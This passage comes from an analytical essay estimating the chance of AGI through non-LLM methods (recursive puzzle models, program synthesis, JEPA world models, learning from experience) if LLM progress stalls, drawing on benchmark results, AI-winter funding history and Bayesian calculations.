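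Two groups improved the method in 2026. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, noticed that TRM often finds a correct answer and then overwrites it. In their Sudoku test its accuracy peaked at 62% and fell to 58% as the loops continued. Their own model, InfiLoop, learns how much of each revision to accept:

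$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,(z_t - h_{t-1})$$

Here *h* is the state the model carries from one loop to the next, *z* is the proposed new state, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. When *γ* is close to 0, the state barely changes. InfiLoop solved 97.9% of the Sudokus and kept improving with more than 20,000 steps of computation.

In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) changed one design choice at a time across six kinds of puzzle. Training details explained much of the difference between models, and separate fast and slow networks weren't necessary. Looping does help, since their best model, with 13.6 million weights, scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1, while a network without loops reached 33.5%.

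These models solve Sudoku puzzles far better than LLMs do. The LLMs that Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested solved none. But a short conventional program can solve any Sudoku, and LLMs can write and run such programs. Shakhvalieva and colleagues present their model as a tool that an LLM could use for narrow problems, not as a rival to it.

### Searching for programs

Chollet favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns every example input into the matching output, then runs that program on the test input. A handful of examples can be enough, and the system can check a candidate program against them before it answers. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so the search needs good guidance.

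In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far this can go without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, uses hand-written pattern detectors to suggest pieces of a solution, then evolves candidates and favours those that describe the examples most compactly. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, a neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, it scored 31.5%, which suggests that the two solve partly different puzzles. A variant of AlexNot also recovered known equations from noisy measurements. Case and Danger call the project a proof of concept and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

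Other researchers guide the search with an LLM. ARC Prize (2025) describes SOAR, which retrains an LLM on its own attempts to write programs and reaches up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. Such systems are promising, but they are hard to count as a route to AGI without LLMs.

ARC-AGI-2 allows the most direct comparison:

| System | Weights | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 2% | ARC Prize, on hidden puzzles |
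| TRM | 7 million | 8% | Its developer |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | 13.6 million | 11.7% | Its developers |
| AlexNot | None | 13.3% | Its developers |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 13.6% | Its developers |
| URM | 14 million | 16% | Its developers |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (an LLM) | Not published | 37.6% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 3 Pro (an LLM) with added rounds of revision | Not published | 54% | ARC Prize |

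The developers' own scores may be a little high. Li and colleagues got 4.6% from the released version of TRM, compared with the 8% its developers reported, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues got 7.5% from a smaller URM they trained themselves.

Both LLM scores date from December 2025, so the recursive models of autumn 2026 were still far behind the LLMs of a year earlier. Li and colleagues' paper can give a different impression because they compare InfiLoop only with LLMs from about the first half of 2025, the best of which scored 4.9%. However, the December 2025 LLM scores may be inflated. ARC Prize noticed Gemini 3 using the puzzles' colour codes correctly without being told them, which suggests that it had seen a lot of similar material in training.

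The small systems are much cheaper. Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 a puzzle, about 60,000 times as much as AlexNot. That would matter if the efficiency carried over to a broad range of tasks, but so far researchers have shown it mostly on puzzles with small grids and exact answers.

### World models that predict in an abstract space

LeCun's programme is aimed at the physical world, and its central idea is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to model the flicker of every leaf. A JEPA first converts each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts only the next embedding, so it can ignore details that it can't predict. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) writes the quantity that training tries to minimise, averaged over the data, as

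$$\left\| P\big(E(o_k), g(a_k)\big) - E(o_{k+1}) \right\|^2 + \lambda R(E)$$

The encoder *E* turns an observation *o* into an embedding, *g* does the same for an action *a*, and *P* predicts the next embedding. The first term is the prediction error. The second term penalises the encoder for giving every observation the same embedding, which would reduce the prediction error to zero but make the predictions useless. To plan, the system predicts the results of many sequences of actions and picks the one whose final embedding is closest to that of the goal.

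The best-known example is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which trained on more than a million hours of internet video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that after further training on just 62 hours of robot video, the system could control a robot arm in places it had never seen, and grasp and move objects if people supplied the intermediate goals. But planning was slow. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the system took about 16 seconds to plan each action, though a method that generates pixels took about four minutes.

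*LeWorldModel* (2026), by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues including LeCun, made the method much simpler. The model has 15 million weights, trains on one graphics chip in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks. Its prediction error also rises when it is shown physically impossible events. Raising the success rate of planning has been harder than speeding it up. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports success rates of 68.9% for LeWorldModel, 71.2% for V-JEPA 2 and 75.8% for UniJEPA itself, and *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls results in this area "promising yet still limited".

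No good LLM scores exist for comparison with these results, because chatbots aren't normally given the same tests. The closest competitors are vision-language-action models, which extend an LLM-like network to control robots. Some researchers already combine the two approaches. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) mentions a system that adds V-JEPA-style features to a vision-language-action model, and V-JEPA 2's developers connected their model to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos.

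The lack of a win over LLMs is therefore weaker evidence here than on ARC-AGI-2. But moving objects towards goals people have chosen is still a long way from being able to do virtually any cognitive task. A JEPA would also need a way to choose its own goals and to plan over months rather than seconds.

### Learning from experience

Sutton and AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, argue that AI should learn mainly from its own actions and their results, and much less from human text. AlphaZero did this for board games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner. The test most relevant to their idea is now ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to find out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning.

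The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level is scored by comparing the system's number of actions with that of the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, and squaring the ratio. A system that needs ten times as many actions as the person gets 1%, so blind trial and error earns almost nothing. People could solve all the games, while the best LLM at release scored 0.37%. ARC Prize had said beforehand that it expected the new format to require new ideas.

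The three best open entries in the first half of the year all ran on LLMs (ARC Prize, 2026), although the contest had seemed to suit methods that learn by acting. The winner came from Tufa Labs, which had won an earlier preview contest with Stochastic Goose, a small network without a language model that learned, while playing, which actions changed the screen. The team credited much of its improvement to better base models and found that hand-made tools made its results worse.

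Then, on 3 September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with a standard set-up that let it keep notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If an unfamiliar method had gone from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months, people would rightly have called it an early sign of a new paradigm. OpenAI may have needed new ideas to reach that score, but if so, they worked inside an LLM. The competition's final results, due on 4 December (ARC Prize, 2026), could still include a strong entry not based on an LLM.

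Continual learning is harder to judge, because some of the systems above already change their weights while they work on a problem. The most extreme is CompressARC, which has only 76,000 weights. It starts from random values for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1 this way, but discards what it has learned after each puzzle. A useful continual learner would have to retain what it learns and add new skills without damaging old ones.

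The lack of such a product is weak evidence that the problem is hard, because the reason may be commercial. As one participant in a discussion of Alexander's essay suggested, developers replace their models every few months, so a customer who had spent months teaching its own copy would have to start again after each upgrade.

### Architectures that match the transformer

A transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM need less computation on long texts because they keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with each new word. In many tests they predict text about as well as a transformer of similar size, but none has clearly overtaken the transformer.

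Byrnes's readers disagreed about whether this parity means that architecture hardly matters or that all these networks share a limit. ARC Prize's experiment with HRM fits the first reading, since an unusual design and an ordinary transformer scored within five points of each other. The second reading is plausible because the networks all learn to predict the next word of the same kind of text. Settling which is right would require changing what a system learns from or how it learns while keeping the architecture fixed, rather than comparing these networks with each other.

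Both readings imply that replacing the transformer with another of these architectures wouldn't get LLMs past a stall, either because architecture hardly matters or because the architectures share a limit. A successor would probably have to be trained differently, which makes Mamba and its relatives poor candidates and JEPA a somewhat better one.

Most comparisons of new architectures use models much smaller than the leading LLMs. An architecture whose advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's did, could therefore only match existing ones in those tests but outperform them at large scale.

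Useful components of other systems can also be added to LLMs. *DeepLoop* (2026) found that the same rule for keeping repeated layers stable worked in both a looped language model and HRM. If AGI turned out to need looping, the resulting system might well be an LLM with loops.

### How little money goes into the alternatives

Safe Superintelligence announced in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion, and LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, announced about the same amount in March 2026. Together, these sums equal about 2% of the roughly $100 billion that frontier AI companies now earn in a year, mostly from LLMs. The comparison is rough because it leaves out other start-ups, later funding rounds, universities and large companies' own research, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 and Samsung's TRM. But the alternatives would look well funded only if the true share were several times higher.

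Individual projects are cheaper still. ARC Prize spent $148.50 training and testing HRM on ARC-AGI-1, while just running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000. Nobody has tried HRM or AlexNot with resources close to those behind an LLM, so their low scores don't show what they could do at scale. There is also little sign yet that they would benefit from more resources. A larger network made TRM worse, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues found that extra capacity helped on some kinds of puzzle but not others.

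However, anyone who argues that compute is cheap can't easily blame a lack of results on a lack of money. If a human lifetime's worth of computation costs $200,000, then $1 billion pays for 5,000 such runs. On that view, AMI Labs or Safe Superintelligence can already afford the whole search for the algorithm, and if neither has results in a few years, it will probably be because the algorithm is hard to find.

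### How much the lack of early signs should count

None of these programmes looks like an early successor to LLMs yet. How much this should lower a forecast depends on whether a successor's promise would be visible by now. If progress is gradual, a method that will produce AGI by 2036 has a fair chance of already beating LLMs at something important. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method would look irrelevant until shortly before it reached AGI, we should expect weak results today whether or not such a method is coming.

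Bayes' rule turns this into numbers. Suppose that if no other route leads to AGI within ten years, there is a 90% chance of seeing no clear sign today, which leaves 10% for false alarms. On the gradual view, suppose there is a 50% chance of seeing no sign even if AGI is coming, because ten years is a long time and the method may be very young. On the sudden view, that chance is also 90%. The estimates then change as follows:

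| View of progress | Chance of no sign yet if AGI is coming | A 20% estimate becomes | A 5% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 50% | 12% | 3% |
| Undecided | 70% | 16% | 4% |
| Sudden | 90% | 20% | 5% |

The absence of early signs justifies cutting a ten-year estimate by at most a little under half, and by about a fifth for someone undecided between the two views. It should reduce a five-year estimate more, because a method that close to AGI would be more likely to have produced early signs already.

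One can apply the correction to Davidson's prior, because it does not depend on what AI systems can do. Alexander's figures are based on Lindy's law, which already uses the fact that no comparable advance has arrived since the transformer or deep learning, so lowering them for that reason would count part of the evidence twice.

A clear positive sign would change a forecast much more than its absence does. On the gradual view and with the same assumptions, it would raise a 20% estimate to 56%. This assumes that false alarms have only a 10% chance, and HRM shows how easily they occur. Posts about it had more than 4 million views before ARC Prize found that its celebrated design added little. If people treated every result like that as a sign, and the chance of a false alarm were 30%, a sign should raise the estimate only to 29%.

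## What a stall would do to the search for alternatives

The most optimistic estimates rely on rates of discovery from years in which AI was growing. Many researchers and much money have entered the field in the nine years since the transformer, and the forecaster who put the rate of breakthroughs at 8% a year did so in 2025, during a boom. After a stall, the number of people looking for a new method and their budgets would change, so the rate could rise or fall.

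The search for alternatives depends on how much work goes into methods other than LLMs, which is total research effort multiplied by the share those methods get. A stall would probably shrink the total and raise the share. Suppose the share is 10% now and rises to 40%. If total effort halves, other methods get twice as much work as before. If total effort falls by 90%, they get 60% less.

If the annual chance of a breakthrough is proportional to the work, the results are:

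| Annual chance of a breakthrough after the stall | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 58% | 83% |
| 8% | 34% | 57% |
| 4% for five years, then 8% | 18% | 46% |
| 4% | 18% | 34% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% |

Halving the rate from 8% to 4% lowers the ten-year chance from 57% to 34%. The chance falls by less than half because at 8% a year some decades would have brought two breakthroughs, and one is enough. The true effect of either an increase or a decrease is probably smaller, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. These figures are also chances of a breakthrough rather than of AGI, and part of the original 8% was for additions to LLMs.

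### How far funding fell before

The 1970s are weaker evidence of a collapse than people often assume. In Britain, a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI research at most universities. In the United States, most of the money came from DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense. DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years on developing programs to understand speech, then dropped a planned second phase because some of its managers thought the programs had missed their targets. But according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. The agency mainly demanded more progress reports and more useful results.

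The historian Thomas Haigh argues that there was no "first AI winter". He notes that membership of the main professional group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or about 23% a year. Membership measures interest rather than money, but the growth makes it unlikely that researchers were leaving the field.

The late 1980s were worse. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) compares the present boom with the one in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Companies invested about $1 billion in them in 1985 alone, then found that the systems gave unreliable answers outside the cases their rules covered, couldn't learn, and cost a lot to maintain. Investors stopped funding start-ups. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in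 Communications of the ACM.

Public money for research fell much less than this suggests:

| US government funding | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's basic AI research | $44 million (1987) | $36 million (1988) | −18% |
| All basic AI research | $85.5 million (1987) | $86 million (1988) | +1% |
| All AI research, basic and applied | $257 million (1987) | $274 million (1988) | +7% |
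| DARPA's information sciences budget, which includes basic AI research | $35 million (1991) | $22 million (1996) | −37% |

Civilian agencies made up for DARPA's first cut. The funding figures for AI as a whole end in 1988, so they don't cover the later years of the AI winter. If research effort on new methods fell by the same 18–37% as DARPA's budgets, an annual breakthrough rate of 8% would fall to 5–6.6%, and the chance of a breakthrough within ten years would fall from 57% to 40–49%.

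A crash today could cut research more deeply than the one in the 1980s did. The government paid for most basic research then and could keep funding it after the market collapsed. Now many of the leading researchers work for companies, which pay them out of LLM revenue and investors' money. A company that had borrowed to build data centres would still owe interest after its revenue stopped growing, and speculative research is one of the easier expenses to cut. Demski thinks that if investors lost confidence, AI companies would have to survive on what their existing products earn.

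But Senator puts corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, roughly 85 times the 1985 figure after adjusting for inflation. A 90% drop would still leave over eight times as much as in 1985. So a crash could end most giant training runs and still leave enough money to search for other methods, if somebody chose to spend it that way.

### Where the researchers went

Researchers can change subject quickly. Senator counted the papers with LLMs in the title at the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and found two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. If people moved into LLMs that fast, many could presumably move out within a few years.

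After the expert systems bust, AI research became more varied. Communications of the ACM describes new work on robots that react directly to their surroundings, programs that improve by a process like evolution, and reasoning with probabilities. Research on neural networks also revived, mostly outside the elite AI departments. David Rumelhart, who helped popularise backpropagation, worked in psychology, and Geoffrey Hinton soon left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto. This is good evidence that neglected ideas can get more attention when a field is less fashionable.

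But more variety didn't lead to more work on general intelligence. The most fashionable replacement was case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the recorded solution to an old one. It dominated the association's 1990 conference but didn't lead to today's systems. Senator notes that funders came to prefer specific applications, such as understanding images, over general approaches. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more."

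The same thing could happen after LLMs stall. A company with falling revenue might move its researchers to making existing models cheaper, and universities might prefer projects that promise modest results. The rise from 10% to 40% in the example above may therefore be optimistic if it refers to research that could lead to AGI.

### Could the laboratories resume within months?

Scott Alexander expects a much shorter interruption. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stall, he expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try out proposals they already have. He expects one of these to work, and progress to continue from where LLMs stopped at about the same speed.

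Researchers already had plenty of other ideas when the expert systems market collapsed in 1987. The best-known paper on backpropagation had appeared in 1986, IBM had a speech recogniser based on statistics, and Judea Pearl published his book on probabilistic reasoning in 1988. Statistical methods had entered the mainstream of language processing by about 1992, so this replacement took around five years. Neural networks, however, stayed marginal until the 2010s.

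James and Janet Baker's work on speech recognition illustrates the delay. As students at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s, they found that statistics about which words follow each other worked better than the elaborate rules their rivals used. They took the method to IBM, where a mainframe needed about an hour to decode one sentence, and then to an Exxon subsidiary that soon left the business. In 1982 they founded their own company. The National Research Council reports that they released a program for dictating ordinary speech in 1997, 22 years after they finished their doctorates.

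Much of that delay came from slow computers, and Alexander has a good reply on this point. A laboratory whose LLMs had stopped improving would own enormous data centres with spare capacity, so it could spend a few weeks testing ideas that the Bakers had no way to test. It could also test methods at full scale when their advantage appears only with a lot of compute.

"Months" still looks too short. Companies would first have to recognise the stall. One disappointing model could be bad luck, and each company would be tempted to pay for another round of scaling before giving up on a product that earned billions. A new method might also perform badly at first only because nobody had tuned it yet, so a quick test could reject the right one. Alexander gives no argument that the new method would start at the level LLMs had reached. The transformer beat its predecessors almost immediately, but the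 small recursive networks of 2026 are far behind LLMs on most tasks.

The biggest assumption is that one of the existing proposals is good enough. If one is, laboratories should find out fairly soon by testing the proposals on idle compute. Otherwise they will run out of proposals to test and have to wait for a new idea. The chance of a breakthrough would therefore be highest just after a stall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one of today's proposals is sufficient and that trials find it within two years, followed by a 2% chance each year of finding something new. The ten-year chance is 23%, of which 10 points fall in the first two years. If those two years pass without success, the chance of success in the remaining eight is only 15%.

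This is a reason to set the ten-year estimate somewhat higher than a constant rate would imply, and to lower it quickly if the first trials fail.

### Two changes of method since 2022

Abram Demski thinks laboratories can adapt, mainly because they have done it twice. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he says the 2024 release of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model persuaded him that the leading companies are willing to move beyond their current methods when returns diminish.

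He says each change raised the limit on what models can do. A model that only predicts human text can at best do what people can write down in large quantities. With chat training, it learns from people's judgements of its answers, so it is limited by how well people can tell good answers from bad ones, which is a higher limit because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Since 2024, models have also trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model tries many lines of reasoning, and developers reinforce those that reach the correct answer. Human skill is no longer an obvious limit on such problems.

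These look more like extensions of the LLM than new paradigms. Both keep the transformer and start from a network that has already learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also needs a model that sometimes finds the right answer by itself, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. It changes what the model learns from, which is arguably a bigger step than replacing the transformer with a rival architecture, but a laboratory could make this change by adding a training stage to models it already had.

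These examples are also harder to use for predicting what happens after a stall, because both changes kept LLMs improving and so helped to prevent one. They are good evidence that a stall is unlikely, since they show that laboratories can find ways around some obstacles. If LLMs hit a technical ceiling, the laboratories will presumably have tried more changes of this kind and found that they weren't enough. Demski's evidence should therefore lower the probability of a stall more than it raises the probability of AGI after one.

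A new method can be developed quickly once one company has shown that it works. Other companies copied OpenAI's reasoning models within months. A real successor to large language models would probably spread as quickly, as long as its inventors couldn't keep it secret and it ran on the same chips.

### Could stalled language models find their successor?

After a stall, researchers would still have the LLMs built before it, which would probably be better than today's. They could use these models to write code, run experiments and search old papers for neglected ideas.

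The best evidence that AI already speeds up research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the AI Futures Project translated into progress at 1.7 times its historical pace. If AI also sped up the search for other methods by a factor of 1.7, it would make up for most of the loss from halving the effort. An 8% chance of a breakthrough each year would fall only to 6.8%, and the ten-year chance would fall from 57% to 51%.

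But the speed-up METR found is in improving LLMs, where researchers know roughly what to try and can measure whether it worked. Benson-Tilsen accepts that freeing researchers from routine work would help with the search for AGI, but doubts it would make the search much more than twice as fast. He says most researchers never have the kind of idea AGI requires, and even a lucky researcher has one about once in a lifetime, after a long struggle with the subject, so ten times as much spare time wouldn't produce ten times as many of these ideas.

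Suppose half of the time a discovery takes goes into programming and experiments, and the other half into thinking that AI can't speed up. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the search would go only twice as fast. If thinking takes 80% of the time, the limit is 1.25 times as fast. It's unclear which split is closer to the truth, but deep learning's history suggests that experiments matter a lot, because researchers often learned which ideas were good only by testing them.

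Benson-Tilsen has another argument, which the companies could find harder to answer by adding people or chips. He says that research papers record the finished result and leave out most of the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to it, so an LLM trained on them would learn what discoveries look like but not how people make them. Demski points to an experiment in which LLMs saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write down its code, so they can infer things that their training data don't state. Benson-Tilsen replies that the models were attaching a label to a concept they already had. He seems right that recovering a short function is much easier than inventing a new kind of learning.

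Reinforcement learning might fill the gap, since a model that tries to solve problems produces false starts and learns from them. This requires a way to score each attempt. AI research appears to offer one, because a computer can train a small network and test it. But an early version of a new paradigm may score worse than a well-tuned LLM, and a system rewarded for higher scores would then learn to avoid the new paradigm. Something similar may have happened in speech recognition after DARPA introduced annual tests in the 1980s. Every group quickly adopted whatever scored best, and according to the National Research Council, this may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried.

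A more basic objection is that an AI able to invent a better paradigm by itself would have to be about as good as a very good human researcher. If LLMs had reached that level, they would have reached AGI or come close to it, and it would be odd to say they had stalled. So if LLMs stall because they hit a technical ceiling, they almost certainly couldn't find their successor alone. They might still help a person find it. For example, a researcher with a vague theory of learning could write it down in several precise versions, ask an LLM to prove what follows from each, and keep the version with the most interesting consequences. The LLM wouldn't need a new idea, and work that used to take years could take a week.

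That kind of help could matter a lot to the few people who have such theories. It probably wouldn't double the pace of research across the whole field, but it means research after a stall might not be as slow as it was in the 1990s.

### What each kind of stall would reveal

A stall would also be evidence about how hard AGI is, and this depends heavily on the cause.

We would learn the most from a technical ceiling, because it would show that LLMs lacked something important. It should also make people less confident in deep learning generally, and those most optimistic about LLMs should change their minds the most. Demski gave even odds in 2016 that deep learning was the right paradigm for AGI. Suppose somebody with those odds thought that deep learning, if it was the right paradigm, had a 60% chance of producing AGI by 2030. Without AGI by then, their confidence in the paradigm should fall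 from 50% to 29%. If they had expected only a 20% chance, it should fall to 44%.

A stall would make it harder to tell how far AI was from AGI. Benson-Tilsen argues that when an LLM does something impressive, people should conclude partly that AI has become more intelligent, and partly that the task needed less general intelligence than they thought. The second conclusion would look much stronger after a stall, because LLMs would have passed exams and proved theorems without becoming AGI. If the next method did the same things, that would be a poor guide to how close it was to AGI.

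A stall caused by a shortage of chips or money would be little evidence about whether LLMs could reach AGI. Demski notes that if the boom ended in 2029, LLMs might still be only one tenfold increase in training compute away from superintelligence. If compute then grew by 50% a year, the slow rate that 80,000 Hours considers possible, that increase would take almost six years. LLMs might therefore still be the most likely route to AGI within ten years, though progress would be slower. AGI reached this way would count towards the chance of AGI after a stall, but not the chance of AGI by another route.

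The effect also depends on whether money or chips run short. If investors leave, chips become cheap and anyone with a promising method can rent them. If chips run short while demand stays high, they remain expensive and LLM companies keep most of them. The shortage would then help other methods mainly by giving people an incentive to find something more efficient.

A legal halt would not be evidence of how hard AGI is. Its effect on the search for alternatives would depend on its wording and on what led to it. Senator worries that companies racing each other could cause a disaster. Governments would then respond with very broad rules, Senator fears, and funding would dry up for both research and products. A limit on the size of training runs, agreed before any disaster, would leave companies with their money and talent.

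The following figures start from a 2% annual chance of finding a method that would replace LLMs, which is a quarter of the 8%. The adjustments are guesses, meant to show how much the cause of a stall can matter:

| Kind of stall | Work on other methods | Success for the same amount of work | Annual chance | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical ceiling, funding continues | Doubles | Falls by a third | 2.7% | 24% |
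| Technical ceiling, then a crash | Halves | Falls by a third | 0.7% | 6% |
| Chip shortage | Unchanged | Unchanged | 2% | 18% |
| Limit on the size of training runs | Doubles | Unchanged | 4% | 34% |
| Enforced ban on research aimed at AGI | Falls by 90% | Unchanged | 0.2% | 2% |

The estimates in the two rows for a technical ceiling differ by a factor of four solely because of funding. So anyone who thinks a ceiling is the most likely kind of stall has as much reason to study the finances of AI companies as the limits of LLMs. The estimate for the ban depends mainly on how long it lasts. If governments lifted it after three years and work returned to its old level, the ten-year chance of AGI by another route would be 14% rather than 2%, and LLMs could start improving again.
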